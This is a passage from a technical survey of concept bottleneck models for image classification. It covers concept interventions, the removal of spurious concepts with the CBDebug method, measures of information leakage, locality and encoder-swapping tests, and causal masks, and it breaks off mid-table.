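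The three forms had similar concept accuracy in Koh and colleagues' experiments. On the bird images, they got between 3.1% and 3.4% of concept values wrong, and the joint form did best. Linear classifiers trained on an ordinary network's activations got 9.3% wrong, so training for the concepts directly does help. However, Koh and colleagues note that a model can reach high concept accuracy through spurious correlations if the validation images have the same skew as the training images.

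### Reading the head

If the head is linear, its score for class k is b_k + Σⱼ w_kj cⱼ, where b_k is a constant. An auditor can list the weights w_kj for a class, or the contributions w_kj cⱼ for one image. *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou, 2022) makes these lists available for networks that were not trained on concepts. The method takes a concept activation vector for each concept and scores an image by how far its activations extend along that vector. It then trains a linear head on these scores, with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero. If a concept has no example images, its vector can come from CLIP, a model that maps images and text into the same space.

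They applied this to a skin lesion classifier, using eight concepts. Like dermatologists, the head associated blue-whitish veils, atypical pigment networks and irregular streaks with malignant lesions, and typical pigment networks and regular streaks with benign ones. It ranked malignant above benign lesions almost as well as the original network on images from the same collection (0.947 against 0.963), but clearly worse on a second collection (0.736 against 0.821).

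PIP-Net, another type of bottleneck, learns its own concepts and represents them with patches of training images instead of words. According to *MedicalPatchNet* (2025), each concept's score is the strength of its best match anywhere in the image. The weights can't be negative, so a concept can only add evidence for a class. An auditor has to look at the patches to decide whether a concept represents a wing or a stand of bamboo.

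Weights are easy to misread. A weight of 0.5 on a score that ranges from 0 to 10 can change the output by 5, while a weight of 2 on a score from 0 to 1 can change it by only 2. Only differences between classes affect which class the model chooses, so a large weight for "water" means little if every class has the same one. Lists of concepts can also be too long to check. Bénard, Arfib and colleagues (2026), in *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images*, cite a post-hoc bottleneck with about 50 concepts per class on a task with only ten classes. Stammer, Rao and colleagues (2026) address this problem in *AnyBottle* with a method that keeps a few dozen concepts so that a person can review them all. They warn that a model may still use a well-named concept for the wrong reason.

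Even a short list may contain concepts that make no sense. In a linear bottleneck model for classifying everyday objects, Bénard and colleagues found that "ruminant" counted towards birds and "gymnastic apparatus" towards trucks. When they set the contributions of 13 such concepts to zero, accuracy fell from 96.4% to 85.1%. The scores for these concepts were evidently useful for classification, even though their names didn't fit the classes.

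### Correcting one concept for one image

An expert who disagrees with a concept score can replace it and let the head recompute the label. Two such corrections were enough to improve the knee grades. When Koh and colleagues corrected all ten findings, the independent form had the lowest error, as expected, since its head had learned from recorded values. A joint model with λ = 0.01 got slightly worse after the corrections because its head had learned to use scores that did not quite match the findings.

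In the sequential and joint forms of the bird model, the head receives unbounded scores, but the expert can only say "present" or "absent", so each correction has to be converted into a score. Koh and colleagues replaced a concept's score with its 95th percentile in the training data if the concept was present, and with its 5th percentile if not. They corrected related concepts together, so one answer about wing colour corrected all the wing-colour concepts. When they gave the head of a joint model probabilities instead, corrections worked better, but the error before any correction rose from 19.9% to 22.4%.

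The bird results are probably optimistic, because Koh and colleagues smoothed the concept labels by majority vote, so every crow is labelled as having black wings if most crows are. A forum post, *universality and hidden information in concept bottleneck*, describes the same test with the original labels. Inserting them made even sequential models worse, and joint models much worse. Such failures suggest that the scores carry information beyond the concepts they stand for.

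Corrections of this kind also apply to only one image at a time. If a model relies on water, an expert can correct it on one image of a duck, but it will make the same mistake on the next. Yuksekgonul and colleagues therefore edit the head, which changes every later prediction.

### The first test with changed backgrounds

The TravelingBirds experiment gave early evidence that a bottleneck can reduce reliance on backgrounds even before anyone edits it. After the backgrounds changed, the joint bottleneck misclassified 48.2% of the birds, compared with 62.7% for the standard network. The independent bottleneck also misclassified 48.2%, and the sequential one 49.6%, so how the bottleneck was trained made little difference.

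The encoders could have predicted the concepts from the background alone, because in training the background determined the species, and after the majority vote the species determined all 112 concept labels. But to predict "black wings" that way, an encoder would have to learn every kind of background that goes with a black-winged species, and it may be easier to learn what black wings look like.

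### Why deleting a concept can make a model worse

*Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models Through Removal and Retraining* (Enouen and Galhotra, 2025) gives two reasons why setting a spurious concept's weights to zero, the obvious global edit, may not be enough. The remaining concepts may partly encode the deleted one, and the model may have relied on it too heavily to work well without it.

An invented linear head shows the second problem. Let "water" and "webbed feet" be 1 when present and 0 when absent, and let the model predict "waterbird" whenever

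2 × water + 1 × feet − 1.5 > 0.

This model classifies waterbirds on water and landbirds on land correctly, and gets the other two groups wrong. Without "water", the expression is at most −0.5, so the model calls every bird a landbird, including the waterbirds on water that it used to get right. Changing the constant from −1.5 to −0.5 would make it classify all four groups correctly. The head already had a good concept, but its constant was set for a model that also used "water".

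Bénard and colleagues found this pattern on Waterbirds, in a bottleneck model whose head sums a nonlinear function of each concept. They removed background concepts such as "harbor", "lake" and "tree" without retraining. Accuracy on landbirds against water backgrounds rose from 58.0% to 97.7%, but accuracy on waterbirds fell from 89.3% to 36.1% against water backgrounds and from 34.9% to 11.7% against land backgrounds.

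They also tested a linear bottleneck on photographs in which beds appeared mostly with cats in training and with dogs in the test. The model recognised 78% of the test beds, but none after they removed the "cat" concept. Since the test beds had dogs on them, the "cat" score was probably responding to something broader than cats.

### Why plain retraining brings the background back

Retraining the head after the deletion can correct its constant term and let it use concepts it had underused. But the training images still have the same skew, so the head can still lower its training error by using any other background concept.

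Enouen and Galhotra saw this happen in a post-hoc bottleneck trained on Waterbirds. Its five most important concepts for landbirds originally included "forest" and "tree". After removal and ordinary retraining, the list included "bamboo". For waterbirds, "water" appeared after "harbor" and "lake" were removed. The penalty on the weights probably contributes, because when several scores carry nearly the same information, a sparse head tends to keep one or two and give the others no weight. The people removing concepts saw only those in use, so they could not reject "bamboo" until "forest" was gone. *Editable Concept Bottleneck Models* offers a way to remove a concept without retraining from scratch, but removing a concept doesn't change the skew in the images.

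As an alternative, Bénard and colleagues retrained their model with only the concepts they had judged to be about birds. Its accuracy on waterbirds over land rose to 41.3%, but this was still half its 82.7% on waterbirds over water. The dataset's backgrounds are pasted in, so a gap that large suggests that scores with names like "gull-like body" also depend on the background.

### CBDebug: from marked concepts to weighted examples

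Enouen and Galhotra's method, CBDebug, changes the training data as well as the list of concepts. An expert marks the spurious concepts, CBDebug removes them from the model, and the model is then retrained in three stages.

**Label.** The original encoder scores every training image for the marked concepts. These scores, v, replace the background labels that group DRO would need, so the expert only has to judge a list of concepts.

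**Reweight.** The method makes two versions of a table that pairs each image's v with its label y. One keeps the real pairs, and the other shuffles the labels at random, which breaks any link between v and y. A classifier then estimates the probability p that a given pair comes from the shuffled table. The image's weight in retraining is

u = p / (1 − p).

If the tables are equally large and the classifier is perfect, u equals P(v)P(y) / P(v, y). This is how often the pair would occur if background and label were unrelated, divided by how often it does occur.

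For example, the Waterbirds training set has 4,795 images, of which 1,113 show waterbirds and 3,554 have land backgrounds. If bird type and background were unrelated, about 825 waterbirds would be on land. Only 56 are, so each of those should get a weight of 825/56 ≈ 14.7. The table compares such ideal weights with the average weights that CBDebug computed from the concepts one user marked.

| Group | Images | Ideal weight | CBDebug's average weight |
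|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 0.78 | 1.1 |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 5.2 | 2.9 |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 14.7 | 7.1 |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 0.27 | 0.6 |

The order is right, but the correction is too weak. Before weighting, 5% of waterbirds and 95% of landbirds are on land. After weighting, land backgrounds account for about 39% of the waterbirds' total weight and 88% of the landbirds'. With the ideal weights, both shares would be 74%. Some of the shortfall may come from concept scores that respond to the bird as well as the background. If "lake" scores high for any duck, the classifier treats a duck in a forest like a duck on a lake and gives it too little weight.

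**Augment.** A few heavily weighted images can make training unstable, so the method also alters images with low weights. To get the probability of altering an image, it subtracts the image's weight from the largest weight, rescales the result to between 0 and 1, and usually squares it. If weights ran from 0 to 10, an image with weight 0.6 would have an 88% chance of being altered, and one with weight 7.1 an 8% chance. For PIP-Net, the method pastes patches of marked concepts into the image. For the post-hoc bottleneck, it blends in a generated picture of one marked concept at quarter strength. The concept is chosen at random, so an image of a waterbird on a lake may gain bamboo or more water, and it keeps its label.

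Finally, the model retrains on the weighted and altered images. This updates the whole network in PIP-Net but only the linear head in the post-hoc bottleneck, so the post-hoc bottleneck's concept scores keep any flaws they had.

### Results with six users

Six graduate students in computer science marked concepts for both types of model. They worked on Waterbirds and on a version of MetaShift in which cats and dogs correlate with indoor and outdoor scenes. The instructions explained shortcuts with the example of wolves on snow, so the students knew what kind of thing to look for. Worst-group accuracies, with standard deviations, were:

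| Method | PIP-Net, Waterbirds | Post-hoc CBM, Waterbirds | PIP-Net, MetaShift | Post-hoc CBM, MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 71.9 ± 2.7 | 25.8 ± 3.0 | 52.4 ± 2.0 | 84.5 ± 2.2 |
| Removal alone | 74.4 ± 2.2 | 13.9 ± 15.8 | 55.0 ± 2.6 | 73.9 ± 15.0 |
| Removal and plain retraining | 72.5 ± 1.0 | 33.2 ± 6.4 | 53.3 ± 2.1 | 84.4 ± 2.7 |
| Reweighting only | 74.2 ± 4.8 | 55.6 ± 15.2 | 56.1 ± 1.3 | 87.3 ± 1.8 |
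| Augmentation only | 75.5 ± 2.9 | 25.9 ± 11.4 | 55.6 ± 3.3 | 86.3 ± 4.5 |
| CBDebug | 79.4 ± 4.3 | 51.9 ± 16.2 | 57.3 ± 3.1 | 89.3 ± 1.3 |

Removal alone helped PIP-Net a little and hurt the post-hoc bottleneck on both datasets. Enouen and Galhotra suspect that the number of concepts explains the difference. PIP-Net used 100 to 200 concepts, so it could still use others after the removal, while the post-hoc bottleneck used only 10 to 30 and had ignored many relevant ones.

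CBDebug improved on the original model in all four columns. The 26-point gain for the post-hoc bottleneck on Waterbirds is large even with a standard deviation of 16, since the standard error over six sessions is about 7 points. But the sessions aren't fully independent, because pairs of users shared the same three starting models.

There is little evidence that augmentation helps the post-hoc bottleneck on Waterbirds. Reweighting alone scored slightly higher than the full method, but the difference was well within the noise. With PIP-Net, combining the two beat using either alone by about 4 to 5 points. Perhaps altered images are more useful when the encoder can learn from them too.

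After CBDebug, the post-hoc model's top concepts for both classes all described birds, which Enouen and Galhotra take as a sign that the model had stopped relying on backgrounds. But the concept names alone can't show that the background no longer affects the prediction. The list for waterbirds included "orange wings", "orange eyes" and "orange nape", which are not typical of waterbirds, and worst-group accuracy was still only about 52%.

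Both models remain far from the best results on this dataset. Group DRO, which uses background labels, reaches about 91%. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) reports that training directly for background invariance reaches over 90% without labels for the rare groups, even when every training image follows the correlation. In *Coverage-aware Semantic Representation Learning for Underrepresented Visual Concepts* (2026), a model trained on concept labels reached 81.6%, and methods designed to protect the worst group did better. These studies used different networks, so small differences mean little, but a team that cares only about worst-group accuracy has better options than CBDebug. CBDebug's advantage is that an expert can decide which concepts to rule out and then inspect what replaced them.

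### How far the method depends on its user

Enouen and Galhotra list high variance as the first limitation, particularly for the post-hoc bottleneck, whose results depend heavily on its starting point and on randomness in training. A hospital that debugs one model once sees only one of many possible results, so it would need to test the repaired model on examples that break the correlation.

Feedback quality also matters, because inaccurate or hostile feedback could undo the gains. Users who judged the same Waterbirds model agreed 97.9% of the time on PIP-Net's image patches but only 51.4% on the post-hoc bottleneck's words. Some words are ambiguous. Bénard and colleagues counted "lacelike", "matted" and "porous" as background, but they could easily describe feathers.

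Enouen and Galhotra also replaced the users with GPT-3.5-turbo, an older OpenAI language model, which marked more concepts than the students did. On Waterbirds, removing those concepts without further changes gave the post-hoc bottleneck 2.5% worst-group accuracy, while CBDebug reached 58.3%. On CelebA, where gender is the shortcut for blond hair, CBDebug raised worst-group accuracy from 8.7% to 51.3%, but average accuracy fell from 76.2% to 68.7%. These tests had obvious candidates for removal, such as "male face", but a language model without information about a hospital's routines might approve a concept that a local radiographer would reject.

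The third limitation is that the expert marks a concept as spurious for the whole task. In a classifier that sorts photographs into "beach", "camel" and other classes, sand is valid evidence for "beach" but a spurious cue for "camel". Marking "sand" as spurious would weaken the evidence for beaches, while keeping it would leave the camel shortcut in place. This case requires a rule about which concepts may influence which labels.

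## Checking whether concept scores carry extra information

Deleting "water" from a bottleneck model removes a water shortcut only if no other concept score contains information about the water. A concept label is usually yes or no, but a concept score is a number with many decimal places, so it can hold much more information. *Leakage* is information in a concept score beyond the concept it is meant to represent, which the head can use to predict. Because of leakage, a model can predict concepts accurately and have sensible weights but still rely on a shortcut.

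### How one concept can separate three garments

Suppose a model has to tell T-shirts, pullovers and coats apart, and its only concept is "top", meaning a garment for the upper body. All three are tops, so the concept doesn't help distinguish them. If the three are equally common, a model that used only this concept would be right a third of the time.

Now suppose the encoder scores T-shirts 0.97, pullovers 0.98 and coats 0.99. Every score rounds to "present", so concept accuracy is 100%. But the head can call anything below 0.975 a T-shirt, anything above 0.985 a coat and the rest pullovers, and it will never be wrong. Even a linear head can do this. If s is the concept score, let the head compute 0 for "T-shirt", 1,000(s − 0.975) for "pullover" and 1,000(2s − 1.96) for "coat":

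| Garment | s | "T-shirt" | "Pullover" | "Coat" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-shirt | 0.97 | 0 | −5 | −20 |
| Pullover | 0.98 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Coat | 0.99 | 0 | 15 | 20 |

Joint training does little to prevent this. For a garment that is a top, the usual concept error is −ln s, which averages about 0.02 here. The label error is about 0.01 for this head, compared with ln 3, or about 1.10, for a model that can only guess. The leaking model therefore has the lower total error unless the weight λ on concept errors is above about 54. Scores of 0.997, 0.998 and 0.999 with a steeper head would give a tenth of the concept error.

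Leakage can also arise when the encoder never sees the labels. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) points out that a score preserves some of the structure of the encoder's input. An encoder trained only to detect tops might score coats highest because they look least like trousers. A head trained afterwards on those scores could use the difference to tell coats from other tops.

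The differences between the scores could come from anything in the image. They may reflect collars and sleeves, which are genuine signs that nobody listed, or the wall behind the garment, which the model uses as a shortcut if the shop photographed each type against a different one. In both cases the head's only input is "top", so an auditor has no separate input to delete. Weights in the thousands would look odd, but some heads receive ln(s / (1 − s)) instead of s, which spreads the three scores out to 3.48, 3.89 and 4.60 and allows weights 40 times smaller. If an expert corrects "top" from 0.97 to exactly 1, the model classifies the T-shirt as a coat.

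### Surplus accuracy

The easiest test is to train several classifiers to predict the label from the recorded concepts alone. The best classifier's accuracy is an estimate of how well the concepts can predict the label. If a bottleneck model is clearly more accurate, it must be using other information. In the garment example, the best classifier reaches 33% accuracy and the bottleneck model reaches 100%.

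*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) found that concept scores carried extra information in an ordinary bottleneck model on iFMNIST, a set of garment images. It found no extra information in a model with masks that block unwanted paths between concepts.

The comparison is only fair if the classifiers are flexible enough. Suppose a disease is present when exactly one of two findings is present. A linear classifier can't learn this rule from the findings, but a bottleneck with a linear head can, by storing the combination in one of its scores. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, found more leakage in seven of nine comparisons when the head was too simple for the task. Storing combinations this way makes the scores misleading, but it doesn't require information from outside the list of concepts.

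A model can leak even without a surplus. In the usual version of the CUB bird data, the true concept values determine the species, so the best classifier trained on them is always right and no model can beat it. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) makes the test more sensitive by starting with the concepts that correlate least with the class label. It trains one classifier on their true values and another on their predicted scores, and repeats the comparison as it adds more concepts. If the scores of nearly irrelevant concepts predict the class label well, they contain information beyond those concepts. The paper gives the example of a model that recognises men partly by encoding the name of a basketball team in its score for "young".

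*GlanceNets* (2022) describes an even simpler version with handwritten digits. The encoder learns only the concepts "4" and "5", and a classifier uses its scores for these two concepts to tell whether other digits are odd or even. Any accuracy above 50% counts as leakage.

The head may ignore information that these extra classifiers can decode, so the model's own surplus is better evidence that it uses the leak.

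### Measuring leakage concept by concept

Parisini and colleagues measure leakage with two quantities from information theory. The *entropy* H(y) is the uncertainty about y, and the *mutual information* I(a, b) is the amount by which knowing a reduces the uncertainty about b. Write cᵢ for the true value of concept i, ĉᵢ for its score and y for the label. The *concepts-task leakage* score is

CTLᵢ = max(0, [I(ĉᵢ, y) − I(cᵢ, y)] / H(y)).

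CTL is positive when the score is more informative about the label than the concept itself. For the three garments, the score for "top" contains all the information about the label while the concept contains none, so CTL is 1, the maximum.

The *interconcept leakage* score makes the same comparison between two concepts:

ICLᵢⱼ = max(0, I(ĉᵢ, ĉⱼ) / √(H(ĉᵢ)H(ĉⱼ)) − I(cᵢ, cⱼ) / √(H(cᵢ)H(cⱼ))).

Suppose swelling and bone spurs each occur in half of a group of patients and are unrelated. The bone spur score depends only on whether bone spurs are present, but the swelling score has a different value for each of the four combinations of the two findings. The scores then share one bit of information, and their entropies are one bit and two bits, so ICL is 1/√2 ≈ 0.71. An expert who corrected the swelling score might also change the information about bone spurs that the head receives. Parisini and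 colleagues average both quantities over all concepts to compare models.

One test compared two models trained on images of simple 3D shapes, both with perfect concept and task accuracy. When the concept scores were replaced with the true values, one model's task accuracy stayed perfect, while the other's fell to 67 points below that of a head trained on true values. CTL and ICL correctly ranked the second model as leakier.

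Across eight datasets or dataset versions, the correlation between CTL and this kind of loss ranged from 0.49 to 0.84. For an older measure, it ranged from −0.06 to 0.82. Anyone with concept labels can also easily test for leakage by inserting the true values. Parisini and colleagues consider a poor result proof of leakage in an ordinary bottleneck, but they don't think a good result rules it out.

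CTL examines one concept at a time and ICL two, so both can miss information that is spread over several scores. For example, let two scores each vary slightly, and let the variations match only when the hospital used the mobile scanner. If each variation looks random by itself and the two scanners are equally common, CTL and ICL are both zero, yet the two scores together identify the scanner. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, therefore consider all the scores at once:

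I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c).

This is the uncertainty about the label given the true concepts, minus the uncertainty given both the true concepts and the scores. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) uses the same definition. Makonnen and colleagues estimate the two terms with two classifiers. In simulations, the estimates usually fell as leakage fell, but they depended on the type of classifier and were sometimes negative, which is impossible for the true quantity.

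A positive result from any of these measures doesn't show whether the leaked information is a shortcut or a genuine sign. An auditor who suspects a particular feature learns more by testing whether the scores help to predict it once the true concepts are known. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, measured this for known features they had left out of the concept list. On MPI3D, a set of images of a robot arm holding objects, an ordinary bottleneck's scores removed 28% of the total uncertainty about an omitted feature that helps to predict the label, beyond what the true concepts removed, and 7% for one that was irrelevant to the label. On Shapes3D, a set of images of simple 3D scenes, the figures were 18% and 21%, respectively. Scores can therefore contain information that is of no use for the training task.

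A hospital could compare the average "bone spur" score on its two scanners among patients whose records all list a bone spur. A difference would suggest that the scanner affects the score, though patients sent to the mobile scanner may simply have larger spurs. Scanning the same knees on both machines would show whether the scanner itself changes the score.

### Checking where the encoder looks

Leakage measures can miss an encoder that gets the right answer from the wrong part of the image. Suppose a hospital used the mobile scanner for every knee with a bone spur and for no others. An encoder that detects only the scanner would produce scores that match the concept labels exactly. Surplus accuracy, CTL and ICL would all be zero because the scores contain nothing beyond the labels, yet the same encoder couldn't identify bone spurs at a hospital where scanner use was unrelated to them.

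Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, check for this directly. For each concept, they define a *local region*, the smallest part of the image that is enough to determine the concept. For "tail colour", this is the tail. They then use three tests:

- *Locality leakage* is the largest change in a concept's score that one can cause by altering only pixels outside its region.
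- *Locality intervention* is the largest difference in a concept's score between images in which the concept has the same true value.
- *Locality masking* compares how much the score changes when one covers the concept's own region with how much it changes when one covers another concept's region.

The first test used images of triangles and squares whose shapes were independent of one another. Every model had perfect accuracy, but altering pixels outside a concept's region could change its score by at least 0.4 on average, and by more than 0.9 in the deepest networks. The alterations were chosen to change the scores as much as possible, and a camera would be unlikely to produce them. The result shows that accurate encoders can be sensitive to irrelevant pixels, but it doesn't show that this would matter in ordinary use.

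The masking results are more relevant to shortcuts. On CUB, covering the relevant part of the bird changed a concept's score by 0.113 on average, and covering another part changed it by 0.107. The model still predicted the tail's colour when the tail was covered, and Raman and colleagues conclude that it predicts the colour from the head and body. CUB's majority-vote labels would make this easy because they are the same for every bird of a species. On COCO, a set of everyday scenes where the concepts are objects, the two changes differed more, at 0.144 and 0.095.

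The change on CUB may be small partly because most of the 112 attributes are absent from any given bird, and covering the relevant part can't much lower a score that is already near zero. But this wouldn't explain why covering an unrelated part has almost the same effect.

In the intervention test, training on images with more combinations of concepts reduced how much a concept's score varied between images with the same true value. When black wings appear with many kinds of tail, for example, it is harder to infer one from the other.

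An auditor can look for a background shortcut by covering or replacing the background and checking whether the scores for wings and beaks stay the same. This method doesn't work for a shortcut spread over the whole image, such as the noise that Wang and colleagues added to CUB, because the shortcut is also inside the concept regions. It also requires someone to mark those regions. CUB and COCO come with locations for their concepts, but a hospital would probably have to pay radiologists to outline bone spurs.

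### Swapping encoders and heads

The most compute-intensive test requires training several complete models on the same concepts. *Assessing Reliability of Symbol Detection in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez, 2026) connects the encoder of one model to the head of another. If the "bone spur" score represents bone spurs in both models, the combined model should be about as accurate as the originals. Accuracy should fall sharply if each encoder represents the concepts in a way that only its own head can use.

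Five models jointly trained on CUB with full concept labels and λ = 1 averaged 70.7% accuracy with their own heads and 70.2% with each other's, a loss of about half a point. Two modified training methods lost 0.84 and 0.64 points.

They then weakened the concept supervision on a synthetic task in which a model uses ten concepts to sort coloured shapes into five classes. In the table, "own encoder" and "another encoder" are the sources of the scores the head receives.

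| λ | Accuracy, own encoder | Accuracy, another encoder | Accuracy, true concepts | Concepts predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 98.5% |
| 0.1 | 100.0% | 26.1% | 33.8% | 56.6% |
| 0.01 | 99.6% | 20.5% | 23.3% | 51.6% |

With λ = 0.01, the models still did their task almost perfectly, but swapped pairs did no better than guessing among five classes. About half the concept values were wrong, so the concept names had become meaningless. The results varied widely between pairs (±24.5 points) because some encoders and heads happened to match.

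Simpler tests would also have found the problem in this experiment, because concept accuracy was close to chance and the heads failed when given the true concepts. The results therefore don't show whether swapping can detect subtler leakage, as in the two models with perfect concept accuracy that Parisini and colleagues compared. Swapping does have the practical advantage of not requiring concept labels for the test images.

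The small loss on CUB is also weak evidence against a shortcut. Encoders trained on the same skewed images may all learn to recognise black wings by the bamboo behind them, which would make their scores interchangeable. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez acknowledge that an encoder can use a blue background to detect wings even when it learns from concept labels. Swapping would be more informative if the encoders were trained at different hospitals, with different scanners and routines.

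Disagreement between encoders can also show which individual predictions to distrust. For one photograph of a groove-billed ani, a black bird, the five encoders estimated the probability of grey legs as 0.02, 0.59, 0.97, 0.03 and 0.99. The model misidentified the bird as a shiny cowbird, and uncertainty about leg colour accounted for much of the uncertainty in that prediction.

### What the remedies cost

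The simplest way to reduce leakage is to give concept errors more weight (λ) in training. Parisini and colleagues found that raising λ reduces leakage until it levels off above zero. When λ was above about 10, models often learned the task poorly or leaked more. Supervision can also be weak because there are too few concept labels, which a larger λ can't fix.

Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez instead train one encoder with five heads and hide a random fifth of the concept scores from each head. This makes a private code less useful, because it has to work for all five heads. With λ = 0.1, their method raised swapped accuracy from 26.1% to 48.6%, still far below the 100% that the ordinary method reached with λ = 1. Their method also offers little protection against a scanner shortcut, because the shortcut would be useful to every head.

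A stricter remedy is to round each score to 0 or 1 before the head receives it. All three garments then have the score 1, and accuracy falls to one third. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* attributes leakage to unrounded scores, but Makonnen and colleagues cite earlier work in which rounded scores leaked too, though less. This could happen, for example, if an encoder marks doubtful knees as having a bone spur only when the images come from the mobile scanner. Its false alarms would then identify the scanner even though every score is 0 or 1. Rounding also discards real uncertainty about the concept, since the head can no longer distinguish a barely visible bone spur from an obvious one.

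Almudévar and colleagues' *minimal* bottleneck keeps continuous scores but adds a term to the training objective that reduces I(Zⱼ; X | Cⱼ), the information that score Zⱼ contains about the image X once one knows the concept Cⱼ. In practice, they choose a target for each concept value, such as 3 for "present" and −3 for "absent", and penalise the squared distance between the score and its target. Training also adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to the scores. For the three garments, the penalty pulls all the scores towards 3, and the noise is larger than the gaps of 0.42 and 0.70 between them.

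The next table compares an ordinary bottleneck, a model that passes binary concepts to its head, and a minimal bottleneck with a strong penalty. Almudévar and colleagues left some useful features out of each concept list. "Extra information" is how much the scores reduce uncertainty about the omitted features once the true concepts are known, as an average percentage of each feature's total uncertainty.

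| Dataset | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, binary | Accuracy, minimal | Extra information, ordinary | Extra information, minimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D | 99.9% | 24.2% | 24.9% | 28.1% | 0.0% |
| Shapes3D | 100.0% | 29.7% | 30.1% | 18.1% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10 (everyday objects) | 73.8% | 68.9% | 70.5% | 18.5% | 17.6% |
| CUB | 77.6% | 75.5% | 73.5% | 3.8% | 2.4% |
| AwA2 (animals) | 91.1% | 89.9% | 88.7% | 1.4% | 0.7% |

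In the first two rows, as in the garment example, the listed concepts predict the label only weakly, so nearly all of the ordinary model's success came from other information. On photographs, the minimal bottleneck lost only two to four points of accuracy, but it removed much less of the extra information, and hardly any on CIFAR-10. Concept accuracy fell by at most half a point, so the models still recognised their concepts.

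Almudévar and colleagues argue that the loss of task accuracy shouldn't count against their method, since it reflects less reliance on unlisted information. They are right if that information was a shortcut, because the accuracy it added would have disappeared at the next hospital anyway. But if it was a genuine sign of disease, such as the shape of the windpipe in COPD, patients would get worse diagnoses.

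Rounding and minimal scores don't help when the encoder detects the concept through a shortcut. If the mobile scanner and the bone spur always occur together in training, a score based only on the scanner can match its target perfectly, and it will still depend only on the scanner after rounding.

When a model leaks because its concept list is incomplete, the best remedy is to add concepts. With "long sleeves" and "opens at the front", the garment model could separate the three classes without leakage. Parisini and colleagues removed concepts from their datasets and found more leakage in 14 of 15 comparisons. They recommend training classifiers on the true concepts before building a bottleneck. They conclude that a task isn't suited to a concept-based model if even flexible classifiers do badly and nobody can supply more concepts.

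### The case for keeping extra information

Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) rejects that conclusion in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*. Experts can rarely list every relevant concept, and labelling them all is expensive, so concept lists are usually incomplete. A model without leakage then has to ignore useful evidence in the image, and few people would accept a large loss of accuracy for a cleaner explanation.

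Espinosa Zarlenga proposes aiming for *benign leakage*, which has two conditions. Split each concept's representation into a part that stands for the concept and a remainder, and write R for all the remainders together. *Sufficiency* requires

I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C),

so R has to contain everything in the image X that helps to predict the label Y beyond the concepts C. *Localization* requires the information about each concept to stay in the part that an expert changes when correcting it. To encourage both, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a term to training that penalises label errors when every concept has its true value. The head then learns to use the concepts and the remainder together.

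The main experiment uses CUB with only 22 of its 112 concepts. One model has 500 unnamed activations alongside the 22 concept scores. The unnamed activations form a *side-channel*, a path from input to label that bypasses the named concepts. This model reached 73.3% accuracy, compared with 47.6% for an independently trained bottleneck without a side-channel. The two models' concept scores were about equally good, and the model with the side-channel gained more from experts' corrections.

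Espinosa Zarlenga also compared the five largest weights for each species in the two models. On average, 4.3 of the five were the same, close to the 4.5 shared by two bottlenecks without a side-channel. Without the extra training term, the overlap was only 2.0. Espinosa Zarlenga takes this as a strong sign that the models use concepts in similar ways.

The overlap is less reassuring for someone checking whether the model relies on a shortcut. If concepts range from 0 to 1, five concepts with a weight of 1 each can add at most 5 to a class's score, but 500 activations with a weight of 0.05 each can add 25. The side-channel presumably accounts for most of the 26-point gain in accuracy, and a list of the five largest weights shows none of that gain.

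These results should satisfy anyone who wants an accurate model that accepts corrections. They show that corrections can work despite leakage, even though leakage made them fail in the garment example. They also support the use of partial explanations. A radiologist may find it helpful to know that a bone spur contributed to a grade, even if other evidence did too. A model without leakage can't explain evidence missing from its concept list either.

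They don't address the use of a bottleneck to detect shortcuts, which depends on the claim that a model without a "scanner" concept isn't using the scanner. Espinosa Zarlenga regards concerns about shortcuts as legitimate, but treats shortcuts as a general problem of neural networks. The sufficiency condition even works against the auditor, because R has to include the scanner if it helps predict severity in the training data beyond what the listed findings explain, so "benign" leakage can contain a shortcut.

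*Concept embedding models* represent each concept with a vector instead of a single number, which allows much more leakage. Parisini and colleagues report that these models' accuracy on CUB stayed essentially the same when up to 90% of the concepts were removed. An auditor who approved the remaining 10% would have learned very little about what the model relied on.

An auditor who needs the extra accuracy is still better off with a separate side-channel than with the same information hidden in the "bone spur" score. The hospital can switch the side-channel off to measure how much accuracy depends on it, test whether it identifies the scanner, and search it for shortcuts that nobody has named. The named scores need their own checks, because the model can still encode information about the scanner in "bone spur" when it has a side-channel.

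## Building the causal graph into the network

An ordinary bottleneck can't enforce the rule that sand counts as evidence for "beach" but not for "camel", because its head connects every concept to every class. It also has no connections between concepts, so an expert can't encode the fact that a past injury makes bone spurs more likely.

A causal graph can express both kinds of knowledge. Researchers have built graphs into networks by cutting connections, computing each concept from its causes, penalising features outside a trusted list, and training hidden activations to behave like the graph's variables. Each method restricts a different part of the network, and most take the graph or the list as given.

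### Cutting connections with masks

*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* introduced CREAM (Concept Reasoning Models), which stores the expert's knowledge in two matrices of zeros and ones. The matrix A_C shows which concepts may influence which other concepts, and A_Y shows which concepts may influence which classes. The paper's main example is a set of garment images. A smaller, invented version has four concepts and four classes. Each row shows what one concept may influence:

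| | Clothes | Goods | Tops | Shoes | T-shirt | Pullover | Sneaker | Boot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothes | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Goods | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tops | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
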